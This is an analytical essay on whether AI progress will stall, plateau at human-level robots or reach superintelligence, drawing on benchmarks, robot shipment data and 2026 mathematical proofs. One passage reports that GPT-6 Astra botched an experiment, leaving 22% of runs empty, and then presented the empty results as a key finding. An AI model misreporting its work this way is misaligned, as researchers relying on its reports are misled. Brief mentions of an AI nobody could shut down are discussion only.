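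This evidence shows little sign of a stall. For nearly three years OpenAI's models improved greatly while their loss barely moved, and now the loss is falling as well. The data support the modest conclusion in the title of Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. They don't show that the faster rate will last, because ten months is a short time to establish a trend.

The same models look less capable in Epoch AI's test of real work. Its researchers gave the models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand against the requirements they would set for an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. On average, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 satisfied 82% of the requirements and OpenAI's GPT-6.2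 Astra satisfied 65%.

The failures often came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment from the previous round, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). GPT-6 Astra then presented the empty results as a key finding about the models.

METR's analysis and Epoch AI's test can both be right because one concerns how fast models are improving and the other how good they are now. They also score different things. Loss is an average over many small predictions, so it reflects every slight improvement, but a piece of work is acceptable only if nearly everything in it is right. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole task right only 36% of the time. At 99% per requirement, it will succeed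 82% of the time. A model can therefore improve for a long time without producing much acceptable work, then become useful rather quickly.

Epoch AI's researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and they now partly automate that step. The researchers remove tasks that models can do, so the finding that no model passed any task is less damning than it sounds. The best score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, which would be very fast progress if the tasks and grading stayed the same. But OpenAI's newer model scored no higher than its predecessor.

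*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger sceptical case from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. One projection from benchmark scores implied that by September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes for real research work. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast, according to Naam. Critics replied that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead. Even if Naam is right, his figures show that progress is slower on messy work than on tidy benchmarks, not that it has stopped.

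### Slow adoption

If a model meets 82% of the requirements, someone still has to find and fix the other 18%. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor built a general theory around obstacles of this kind in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, which both had major effects. They distinguished between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Laboratories can invent methods quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to take decades because it depends on how fast institutions change.

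People who expect a slowdown cite electricity as their main precedent. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. People also need to trust AI before they use it where errors are dangerous, and developers can't let a medical system learn by harming patients the way they let a chess program learn by losing a million games to itself. Much of what workers know about their jobs is not written down, so models can't learn it from text.

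Some recent evidence fits the theory. METR's *Notes* (2026) report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed automatic tests. Cost matters too. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe that the most capable model is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks, and they expect AI's effects to become more uneven across the economy.

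Other evidence goes against a slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. That prediction looks doubtful if Vivalt is right that AI now forecasts such events better than humans, though they were thinking especially of teams of trained forecasters using simple software.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified how far their theory extends. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect much faster change, they agreed that models would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. They also agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the next few years. Narayanan later argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly end all work. He still emphasizes adoption but concedes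 a good deal about capability.

The electricity comparison is imperfect because people had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas a capable AI agent might do much of the work of fitting AI into a business. Epoch AI began automating its charts as soon as a model could make them, without needing a new building. The theory of slow adoption therefore seems stronger for hospitals and construction sites than for software companies. Slow adoption is also compatible with superintelligence, so it is not the scenario Sumner described.

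### Deliberate restraint

AI companies need data centres, and they need local consent to build them. On 3 November 2026, voters in the United States opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026).

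Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These complaints make the votes a serious threat to AI companies because voters who agree about little else can all object to a higher bill, whatever they think about superintelligence. A company might get around the opposition by paying for its own power or building elsewhere. The votes could make expansion more expensive for years without stopping it, and they do little to slow the improvements in algorithms that Kaplan thinks have mattered most.

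Proposals for a pause would limit AI capability directly. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development, but Congress has not passed it.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue for a slowdown now because they think companies cannot yet control advanced AI or keep it secure, and society is not ready for AI that improves itself. They examine a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies agree not to train any model with a lower loss for a few months. Researchers would keep discovering better algorithms during that time, so a company that broke the agreement or waited for it to expire could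 apply them all at once and nearly return to the original trend. Larsen and colleagues also think today's base models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, in which case a limit on pretraining would come too late. They still support the proposal because it would provide some extra time and others could add to it.

A pause of this kind would look like Sumner's slowdown while it lasted, but planners could not count on it to continue.

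### A slowdown that began now

If progress had stopped in early 2025, firms would have spent the following years finding uses for chatbots and the first reasoning models. If it stalled in December 2026, they would be finding uses for AI agents that can work through long tasks on their own. In an early trial, an Epoch AI researcher found that AI failed every task he gave it from his own job. By October, his colleagues were handing one routine task to AI. Other firms would keep finding tasks they could hand over for years after the models stopped improving.

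Prices could also continue to fall. A task that isn't worth giving to the best model today might be worth it at a tenth of the price, even if the model doesn't improve. So employment in some occupations could keep shrinking during a long stall in AI research.

A stall that began now would also be less likely to last than one that began in 2025, because researchers would have much better AI to help them end it. Limits on electricity or chips would still apply, but a shortage of ideas might end sooner.

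### How to tell that a slowdown has begun

The doubling time of METR's time horizon is a useful indicator of a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the group's updated estimates, reports that the horizon had been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, and that among newer models it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. A return to seven months would be a real slowdown, though far from a stall. The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but one plausible error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

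Flat scores on an old test are weak evidence of a slowdown, because a model that already answers almost everything correctly has little room to improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. Flat results from one company are not enough either, as OpenAI's loss between 2023 and 2025 showed. Outsiders may also notice a slowdown late, because companies have more capable models that they have not released.

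| Kind of slowdown | Evidence that it has begun | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities stall | For a year or more, new models from several companies do no better on fresh, difficult tests, despite more computing power | Models reach the top of old tests, or one company has a failed training run |
| Slow adoption | Models keep improving, but firms hand few additional tasks over to them | Employees use AI without telling their managers |
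| Deliberate restraint | Companies leave models untrained or data centres unbuilt because of a rule or a vote | Companies move the work elsewhere |

A collapse in AI investment would get the most attention, but it could have several causes. Investors might withdraw because models had stopped improving, because customers were slow to pay for good models, or because the companies couldn't get permission to build. Only the first would be evidence of the slowdown Sumner described, although a shortage of money could eventually cause a slowdown too.

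## The case for human-level robots without superintelligence

In Sumner's middle scenario, AI improves until machines can do nearly all human work, but for a good while it does not go far beyond that. The scenario holds that AI will match a competent person across the range of human skills without far exceeding that level, and that robots will become good enough and cheap enough to do physical work. Economists often start with AI's mental abilities. Trammell and Korinek, for example, define AGI by mental work alone and treat robotics as a slower development that extends AI to physical labour.

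In the claim about minds, "human-level" has to mean that AI stays near ordinary human competence in enough important skills to fall short of superintelligence. It can't mean ordinary competence in every skill, since a robot plumber running a current language model would know more law than most of its customers. Superintelligence requires breadth, so a few persistent weaknesses, such as poor judgement on long projects, might be enough to make the claim true. A human-level world could therefore contain machines with many superhuman abilities.

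### Reasons to expect such a world

Sumner leans toward this scenario but gives little argument for it. When a reader of his post guessed that AI had reached a plateau that would last the rest of their lives, Sumner replied that progress slower than the optimists assume was more likely. Even with slower progress, he found it hard to see how AI would not gradually transform the economy, "one robot at a time".

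Engineers who try to match human abilities know that their target is physically possible, because people exist. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and human hands can thread a needle and lift a suitcase. Nobody has comparable proof that a mind far above ours is possible. Most jobs require competence, not genius, so firms would buy adequate robots in enormous numbers even if nobody could build anything smarter. Neither point implies that AI would stop at the human level, but together they make human-level robots a less speculative goal than superintelligence.

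*Three AI Futures*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes a related view from the writer S. M. Sohn, who thinks automation could supply abundant food, energy and goods at almost no cost without AGI. In his account, machines first take over individual business roles, then whole companies, and finally government. The article calls this utopia unlikely, although it reports that automation has already gone surprisingly far at every stage. It also expresses doubt that intelligence is computable, because nobody knows how to describe performance skills or common sense in a form a computer can process. If that doubt is correct, both claims in the middle scenario are questionable. But the lack of a description is only weak evidence that a skill is out of reach, since machines learned to recognise faces from examples without anyone writing down how to do it.

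### Hanson's economy of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson described an economy of human-level machine minds in far more detail than Sumner, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* and later in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulation, software that reproduces a particular person's brain cell by cell and so behaves as that person would. Hanson assumed that three technologies would mature: scanners that can record a whole brain in fine detail, models of how each type of brain cell processes signals, and computers cheap enough to run the result. He also assumed this would happen before anyone built human-level AI by another route. Engineers could then copy a mind without understanding how it works, but without that understanding they could not make it much smarter, so ems would stay near human level.

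Hanson then applied ordinary supply and demand to minds that their owners can copy. A firm that needs a lawyer copies the best one available, so most ems descend from a few exceptionally productive people. Copying continues until an em's wage barely covers the cost of the hardware it runs on. A typical em thinks perhaps a thousand times as fast as a person. Most ems do office work in virtual surroundings. Some have physical bodies, and small bodies suit fast minds because short limbs can move back and forth more quickly. The *Spectrum* article describes "brainy bugbots" packed into skyscrapers by the billion. Output doubles every month or so. Biological humans can't compete for jobs, so those who have investments live on them.

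Several of these results don't depend on scanning a brain. AI companies already run many copies of one model at once, and a firm that could use the best model for every job would have little reason to use the second best. The human-level limit is harder to apply to today's AI, because its developers do know ways to improve it.

The speed of ems also makes their scenario hard to classify. At a thousand times human speed, an em does a year's thinking in under nine hours. Hobbs and colleagues count the ability to do human intellectual tasks faster, or on a larger scale, as one way for AI to exceed human level. By that standard, Hanson's world might belong in Sumner's third scenario, even though no em is cleverer than the person it copies. Hanson also thought the age of ems might last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaced it. A finance ministry would have little opportunity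 to make medium-term plans for a human-level economy that runs this fast.

### What a billion robots would take

Hanson's minds mostly don't need bodies, but Sumner's scenario includes billions of robots. The table shows roughly what one billion robots would involve. The assumed price is close to a reported figure, and the other assumptions are round numbers chosen to show the scale.

| Requirement | Assumption for each robot | Total for one billion | Comparison |
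|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 20 hours a day, 350 days a year | 7 trillion hours a year | About what the world's 3.6 billion workers supply at 2,000 hours each |
| Price | $30,000 | $30 trillion | About a quarter of a year's world output |
| Electricity | 500 watts while working | 3,500 terawatt-hours a year | A little over a tenth of world generation |
| Materials | 70 kg | 70 million tonnes | Roughly half the weight of the cars the world builds in a year |
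| Rare-earth magnets for motors | 2 kg | 2 million tonnes | Several years of world production |

The number of robots needed depends most on their working hours. A robot that works at a person's pace for 20 hours a day replaces three and a half full-time workers, so one billion robots could supply as many hours as the whole human workforce. At half that pace, the world would need two billion. Not all of these robots would have to look like people, since a self-driving lorry also replaces a driver.

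None of the totals looks impossible if spread over a decade or two. Of the materials listed, magnets would be in shortest supply, though designers could probably use fewer or find substitutes. The car industry already handles more material than this by weight every year. But a humanoid has dozens of motorised joints, so factories would need to make tens of billions of small, precise motors and gears, which is very different from pressing steel panels.

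Growth in output is easier to estimate from recent figures. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) forecast that makers would ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, 210% more than in 2025. They had shipped over 38,000 by the end of September, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), so the forecast looks about right. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, expects slower growth of about 70% a year, from 60,000 robots in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

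To get from 50,000 robots a year to one billion, output must grow 20,000-fold:

years needed = ln(20,000) / ln(1 + annual growth rate)

At 210% a year, this takes 8.8 years, so annual output would first exceed one billion in 2035. At 70%, this takes 18.7 years, so output would reach that level in 2045. On the slower path, the total number of robots ever built would pass one billion about two years before annual output did.

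The starting figure is uncertain, but it has little effect on the billion-robot year. For the first half of 2026 alone, Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids worldwide and Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted over 19,000 from China, or 77.9% of the total, which implies about 24,000 worldwide. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reported that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. The firms probably define a humanoid differently. Doubling the starting figure would bring that year forward by only seven months at the faster growth rate and sixteen months at the slower one.

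The growth rate matters most, and nobody has a good basis for projecting it over 20 years. Even forecasts for a single year have changed a lot. By the start of July, Morgan Stanley had raised its estimate of China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Chloe Liao, 2026). The research firm Omdia thinks annual shipments could pass one million by the early 2030s, as Fortune (2026) reported. The slower path reaches one million in 2032, which is consistent with Omdia's forecast. The faster path produces 4.6 million robots in 2030, and production would then need to keep tripling until it was more than ten times the car industry's annual output. Growth of 210% from a tiny base is a poor guide to whether production can expand that much.

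Factories may be able to expand quickly, though. The Chinese company PrimeBOT went from its 5,000th "personal robot" to its 10,000th in two weeks, according to a company statement in *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026). At that rate, PrimeBOT alone would make 130,000 a year. Long-run growth also requires customers to find enough for the robots to do, which is harder than expanding production.

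### Robots in late 2026

Most humanoids do not yet do the jobs that Sumner has in mind. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of shipments went to entertainment, performance, research and the collection of training data, according to Counterpoint Research. Service and guidance work, such as in shops, took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%. Factories and warehouses worldwide therefore received about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots shipped. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places, Eastmoney reported.

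Ordinary industrial robots are a large and mature business. Firms installed about 542,000 of them in 2024, while sales of humanoids for industrial and professional use came to only about 7,000 in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (Kitson, 2026). But most industrial robots are fixed machines that do one job in a place built around them. They show that automating physical work can be profitable, but not that a robot can walk into an unfamiliar building and fit a boiler.

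MERICS, a research institute that studies China, reported that the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese robot maker, said humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". He has no obvious reason to understate his own product's performance, so the true figure is unlikely to be much higher. MERICS adds that the robots lack dexterity.

Many employers would accept a robot that works at half a person's pace if that were its only problem. AgiBot, the largest maker, took in close to $300 million in revenue and shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its average price was so at most about $31,000, and less if some of the revenue came from other products. If a $30,000 robot lasts three years at 7,000 hours a year, it costs $1.43 an hour, or under $3 for an hour's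 worth of human work. Many of AgiBot's robots were small models for shows and rental, and a factory robot probably costs more, but even at $90,000 the same work would cost less than $9. These estimates exclude electricity, repairs and supervision.

If humanoids could do general factory work at roughly that cost, manufacturers would be buying far more than a few thousand of them. The main obstacle is probably that the robots can do only a few tasks or fail too often, rather than their price.

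People can easily underestimate how reliable a robot needs to be. A robot that moves a part once a minute for 20 hours makes 1,200 moves a day. If 99% of them succeed, it still makes 12 mistakes a day, and someone has to stay nearby to deal with them. At 99.9%, it makes about one. A two-minute demonstration can look perfect at either success rate, and shipment figures don't measure how often robots fail after delivery.

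Manufacturers are at least moving past single trials. AgiBot has put groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. UBTech raised its 2026 shipment target for its factory robot, the Walker S, to 5,000, up from between 2,000 and 3,000. Galbot, another Chinese company, says it successfully tested its robots on production lines at the battery maker CATL.

Robots that do housework are further off. UBTech has launched a brand of home robots, but it promotes them for companionship, education and entertainment rather than chores. Homes are harder for robots than factories because every kitchen is different and people won't rearrange theirs to suit a robot.

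### Why physical skill lags

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily make a computer play draughts like an adult, but could hardly give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, so we do both without noticing how much work they take. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we are not very good at it.

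Evolution explains why people misjudge the difficulty of physical tasks, but it is less useful for predicting what machines will learn next. Language also evolved recently, yet computers were terrible at it for decades. They improved when developers trained large models on the enormous amount of text people had already written for other purposes. Nobody had kept a similar record of movement. Video shows a hand picking up an egg but not how hard the fingers press. The experts who advised Hobbs and colleagues expected robotics to progress more slowly than mathematics or programming, partly because of this shortage of data.

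Robots can also collect experience only as fast as the physical world allows. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself in a day, but a robot learning to stack plates must stack them one at a time, and a person must clean up when it breaks one. Simulation is much faster, but skills learned there may fail on real objects because friction and soft materials are hard to model accurately.

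Safety concerns further slow the deployment of robots. Nobody can review a robot's movements before it makes them, the way a person can read a chatbot's draft before sending it. A 70 kg robot that falls over in a crowded kitchen may hurt someone. Employers can fence the robot off or slow it down, but both reduce its value.

Companies are now trying to create the missing training data. Leju, a Chinese maker, has placed its robots in several centres that produce it, and unstaffed pharmacies serve as training grounds as well as shops. A robot sold for data collection does no ordinary work, but its data may help a later model do some. The small share of humanoids in factories is therefore less discouraging than it looks.

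Many robots now use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Newer designs add a world model, which predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. Counterpoint Research reports that combining the two helps robots adapt to changing surroundings and take on new tasks with few examples or none. That would ease the data shortage considerably, but Counterpoint sells research on this industry and gives no success rates.

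### If minds run ahead of bodies

A reader of Sumner's post objected that people were confusing AI with robots. He saw little reason to expect progress in robotics to speed up suddenly just because AI had improved. Robot vacuum cleaners, he said, had been on sale for over two decades and still couldn't manage stairs. He recalled that a decade earlier people had confused electric cars with self-driving ones and expected both within five years. Another reader said he would call it a revolution when AI could replace plumbers.

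The vacuum cleaner is a weak example, since most of those machines ran simple software and had no arms, so their failures are little evidence of what a modern model could do with a good body. The general point still holds. Hobbs and colleagues rated possible futures for 2030 on a scale where five is roughly human level, and their ratings show how far AI's mental and physical abilities might diverge.

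| Case | Problem solving | Vision | Physical manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, late 2024 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Simple Robots | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Digital-Only AI | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Accelerates | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| AGI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Superintelligence | Above 5 | Above 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the starting point, problem solving scored no higher than physical skill. AI has since proved famous theorems, while humanoids in factories work at half speed, so events up to late 2026 look more like the Digital-Only AI variant than the Simple Robots one. In the Digital-Only AI variant, AI handles professional computer projects that would take a person about a month, but its physical ratings stay the same. Its vision also stops improving, because interpreting a cluttered room is part of the same problem.

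Sumner's middle scenario corresponds to the AGI case, where everything reaches five. If robot bodies keep lagging, the more likely middle world is a further stage of Digital-Only AI, in which machines do most desk work and people still do the plumbing, nursing and building. Sumner agreed with the second reader that AI would probably replace office workers before plumbers. A digital-only world would still be a huge change, but it would lack the robots that are supposed to let everyone stop working.

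The main reply is that better AI would solve robotics. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman describes a world where the number of outstanding AI researchers quickly grows from 10,000 to 10 million or more, most of them AIs. These researchers soon solve the technical problems of controlling robots, and companies rush to build billions of the machines. Once one robot can do a job, its maker can copy the software to every robot with the same body, whereas each human plumber takes years to train.

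How much AI could speed up robotics depends on whether robots mainly lack good software or good bodies. Remote control can help test this. If a person operating a robot remotely can make it cook dinner at a normal pace, its body is good enough and the missing part is software, which AI researchers could improve quickly. If the person can't, someone has to build better hands, which takes longer. Suppose a new robot takes two years to develop, with one year spent on design and programming and the other on building and testing parts. Infinitely fast thinking would only cut the total to one year. AI could also shorten the testing with better simulations, but a gearbox that must survive three years of use would still need some kind of physical trial.

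Building the robots would take time even after someone had perfected the design. On the faster of the two growth paths, fewer than ten million humanoids would exist at the end of 2030, compared with more than three billion human workers. So if superhuman AI arrived by then, people would still be doing most physical work, unless AI had first sped up manufacturing well beyond that path. None of Sumner's three scenarios describes this order of events, and neither does the Superintelligence variant from Hobbs and colleagues, in which robots already match people.

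Shulman's reply also supports Sumner less than it seems to. If making robots capable takes superhuman AI, then capable robots will arrive only after superintelligence, and the middle scenario will never happen. It can happen only if millions of human-level AI researchers can solve robotics without also finding a way to build something smarter than themselves.

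## The case for superintelligence and the limits of prediction

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, but one could be possible because most of the human brain's limits come from biology and aren't limits on intelligence as such. Brain size is constrained because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. The fastest nerve signals travel at little more than 100 metres a second, while signals between transistors travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million 20-watt brains, so its hardware can be much less efficient than neurons.

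Our ancestors had no use for higher mathematics, yet some people today have a talent for it, with brains about the same size as everyone else's. If small differences between brains matter this much, the best human brain is probably not close to the best possible one.

Machines could also pull ahead by being faster than people and, because companies can copy them, far more numerous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993) called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". At a million times our speed, such a mind would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. Vinge doubted that speed alone would be enough, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. But people with minds no better than ours got from stone tools to spacecraft, so a great many fast minds of the same quality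 might achieve a lot.

On some tasks, however, more intelligence stops helping beyond a certain point. Nobody can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and no mind could forecast the weather on a particular day next year, because small measurement errors grow too fast. In the discussion under *Five Worlds of AI*, Barak argued that the future is so uncertain that even a very intelligent AI would be poor at predicting it. Superintelligence is therefore more plausible in mathematics and engineering than in politics or investment.

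### The mathematical results of 2026

AI has now passed the experts most clearly in mathematics. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, proposed in 1859, the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which would limit how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Claude failed, but it improved a known result on the fraction of these zeros that lie on the line.

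On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He did not release a paper, but he released 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

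Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The difference looks trivial, but a computer can find the determinant of an n × n table in about n³ steps, and nobody knew a comparably fast way to find the permanent. The conjecture says there isn't one. Anthropic's proof, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains it, shows that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

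n^(c·(ln n)^(1/3))

for some positive constant c. The exponent itself grows with n, so the total eventually exceeds n³, n¹⁰⁰ or any other fixed power.

These two results were among many. In September, OpenAI had solved another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, by proving that the standard equations for fluid motion have a fatal flaw, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In October, it released 372 results in one day.

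Together they show that AI can find new ideas at the centre of a field where experts had searched for decades. The amount of human help varied. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Three computer scientists who found a faster way to compute the network with the lowest total weight connecting a set of points wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas. The same model satisfied only 65% of the requirements in Epoch AI's test of ordinary office work.

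Mathematics suits AI unusually well, which helps explain the gap. It needs no physical trials, and a model can attempt the same proof many times. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and a program such as Lean can identify a proof that works. A surgeon or a diplomat usually gets one attempt, and no program can check it.

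Even within mathematics, AI's skills are uneven. One of October's results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career trying to prove. She said the proof was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). A human mathematician who could prove the theorem could presumably have explained it better.

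Before an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland had said that an AI able to do so was "not one I'd want to meet", and that jobs for mathematicians would then be "the least of our problems". After the proof, he called it a human triumph and a day for celebration. He had assumed, as many people did, that a machine would need very broad abilities to solve a problem that hard. It needed less breadth than expected, so the proof is weaker evidence of superintelligence than it would have seemed a few years ago. But the effects won't all be confined to mathematics. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) predicts that some of the new algorithms will break encryption now in use. To Aaronson, the week felt like the beginning of a singularity, and he hopes it will be one only for people who work on hard mathematical problems.

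### When forecasters expect it

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, made little change to its forecast dates in August but changed them a great deal on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Even the most bullish of them had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

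The forecasters' main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, so the forecasters' conclusion depends heavily on one rough estimate. They published in a hurry and said their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

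A larger panel gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and members of the public. The dates in the table assume that the milestone arrives this century, so anyone who doubts that would choose a later date.

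| Who | When asked | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) |
| The same researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) |
| Expert panel | April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |
| Superforecasters | April and May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) |
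| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The first two rows come from a survey reported in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The milestones sound almost the same, but their medians are 69 years apart. Automation requires engineers to build the machines and firms to use them, which explains some of the gap but hardly all of it. Even when the definition stays the same, rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

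Timing explains part of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project, because the panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics. Definitions don't explain it, because the Project's last milestone is in most respects harder than the panel's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about four percentage points a year, and AI did so within about a year. One early success doesn't refute the forecast, but it suggests that the experts expected slower progress than they got.

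The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the group's scenario for 2025 to 2027 and found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%, a pace at which a year's predicted progress takes 16 months. That is a respectable record for such a specific scenario. An error of that size would delay a 2027 milestone by much less than the two decades that separate the forecasts. But the group graded itself, and its hardest predictions, those about 2027, have yet to be tested.

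### Singularities and event horizons

Sumner's third scenario is superintelligence, and he says he cannot imagine where it would take the world. The idea that we can't predict what would follow superintelligence goes back to Vinge, who first published it in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and developed it ten years later for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that technology would create superhuman intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

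Vinge wrote that his fellow science fiction writers already faced this problem. They had once set galactic empires millions of years in the future. Now those who tried to extrapolate carefully kept running into what he called an opaque wall, a point beyond which they could not predict, and that point was moving closer to the present.

In the comments under Sumner's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that "event horizon" was the wrong term for this. An event horizon is a black hole's point of no return. An astronaut falling into a very large black hole could cross the horizon without noticing and go on making good predictions for a while. Prediction fails at the singularity in the centre, where the equations of physics stop giving usable answers. Gwern added that AI had probably not reached a point of no return, since an invasion of Taiwan or a large asteroid could still stop it.

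Sumner conceded that he had used the wrong term and had forgotten that the usual one was "singularity". He compared himself to someone who uses "light years" to mean a long time. His phrase is easier to defend than he thought, because nothing inside an event horizon is visible from outside, and he was writing about what people can foresee now.

The distinction is still useful because there could be an event horizon without a singularity, if a company released an AI that nobody could shut down but whose effects were easy to foresee. A company might also have an AI that it could still switch off, even though nobody could foresee its effects. For a government, the point of no return may matter more, since it marks the last chance to act.

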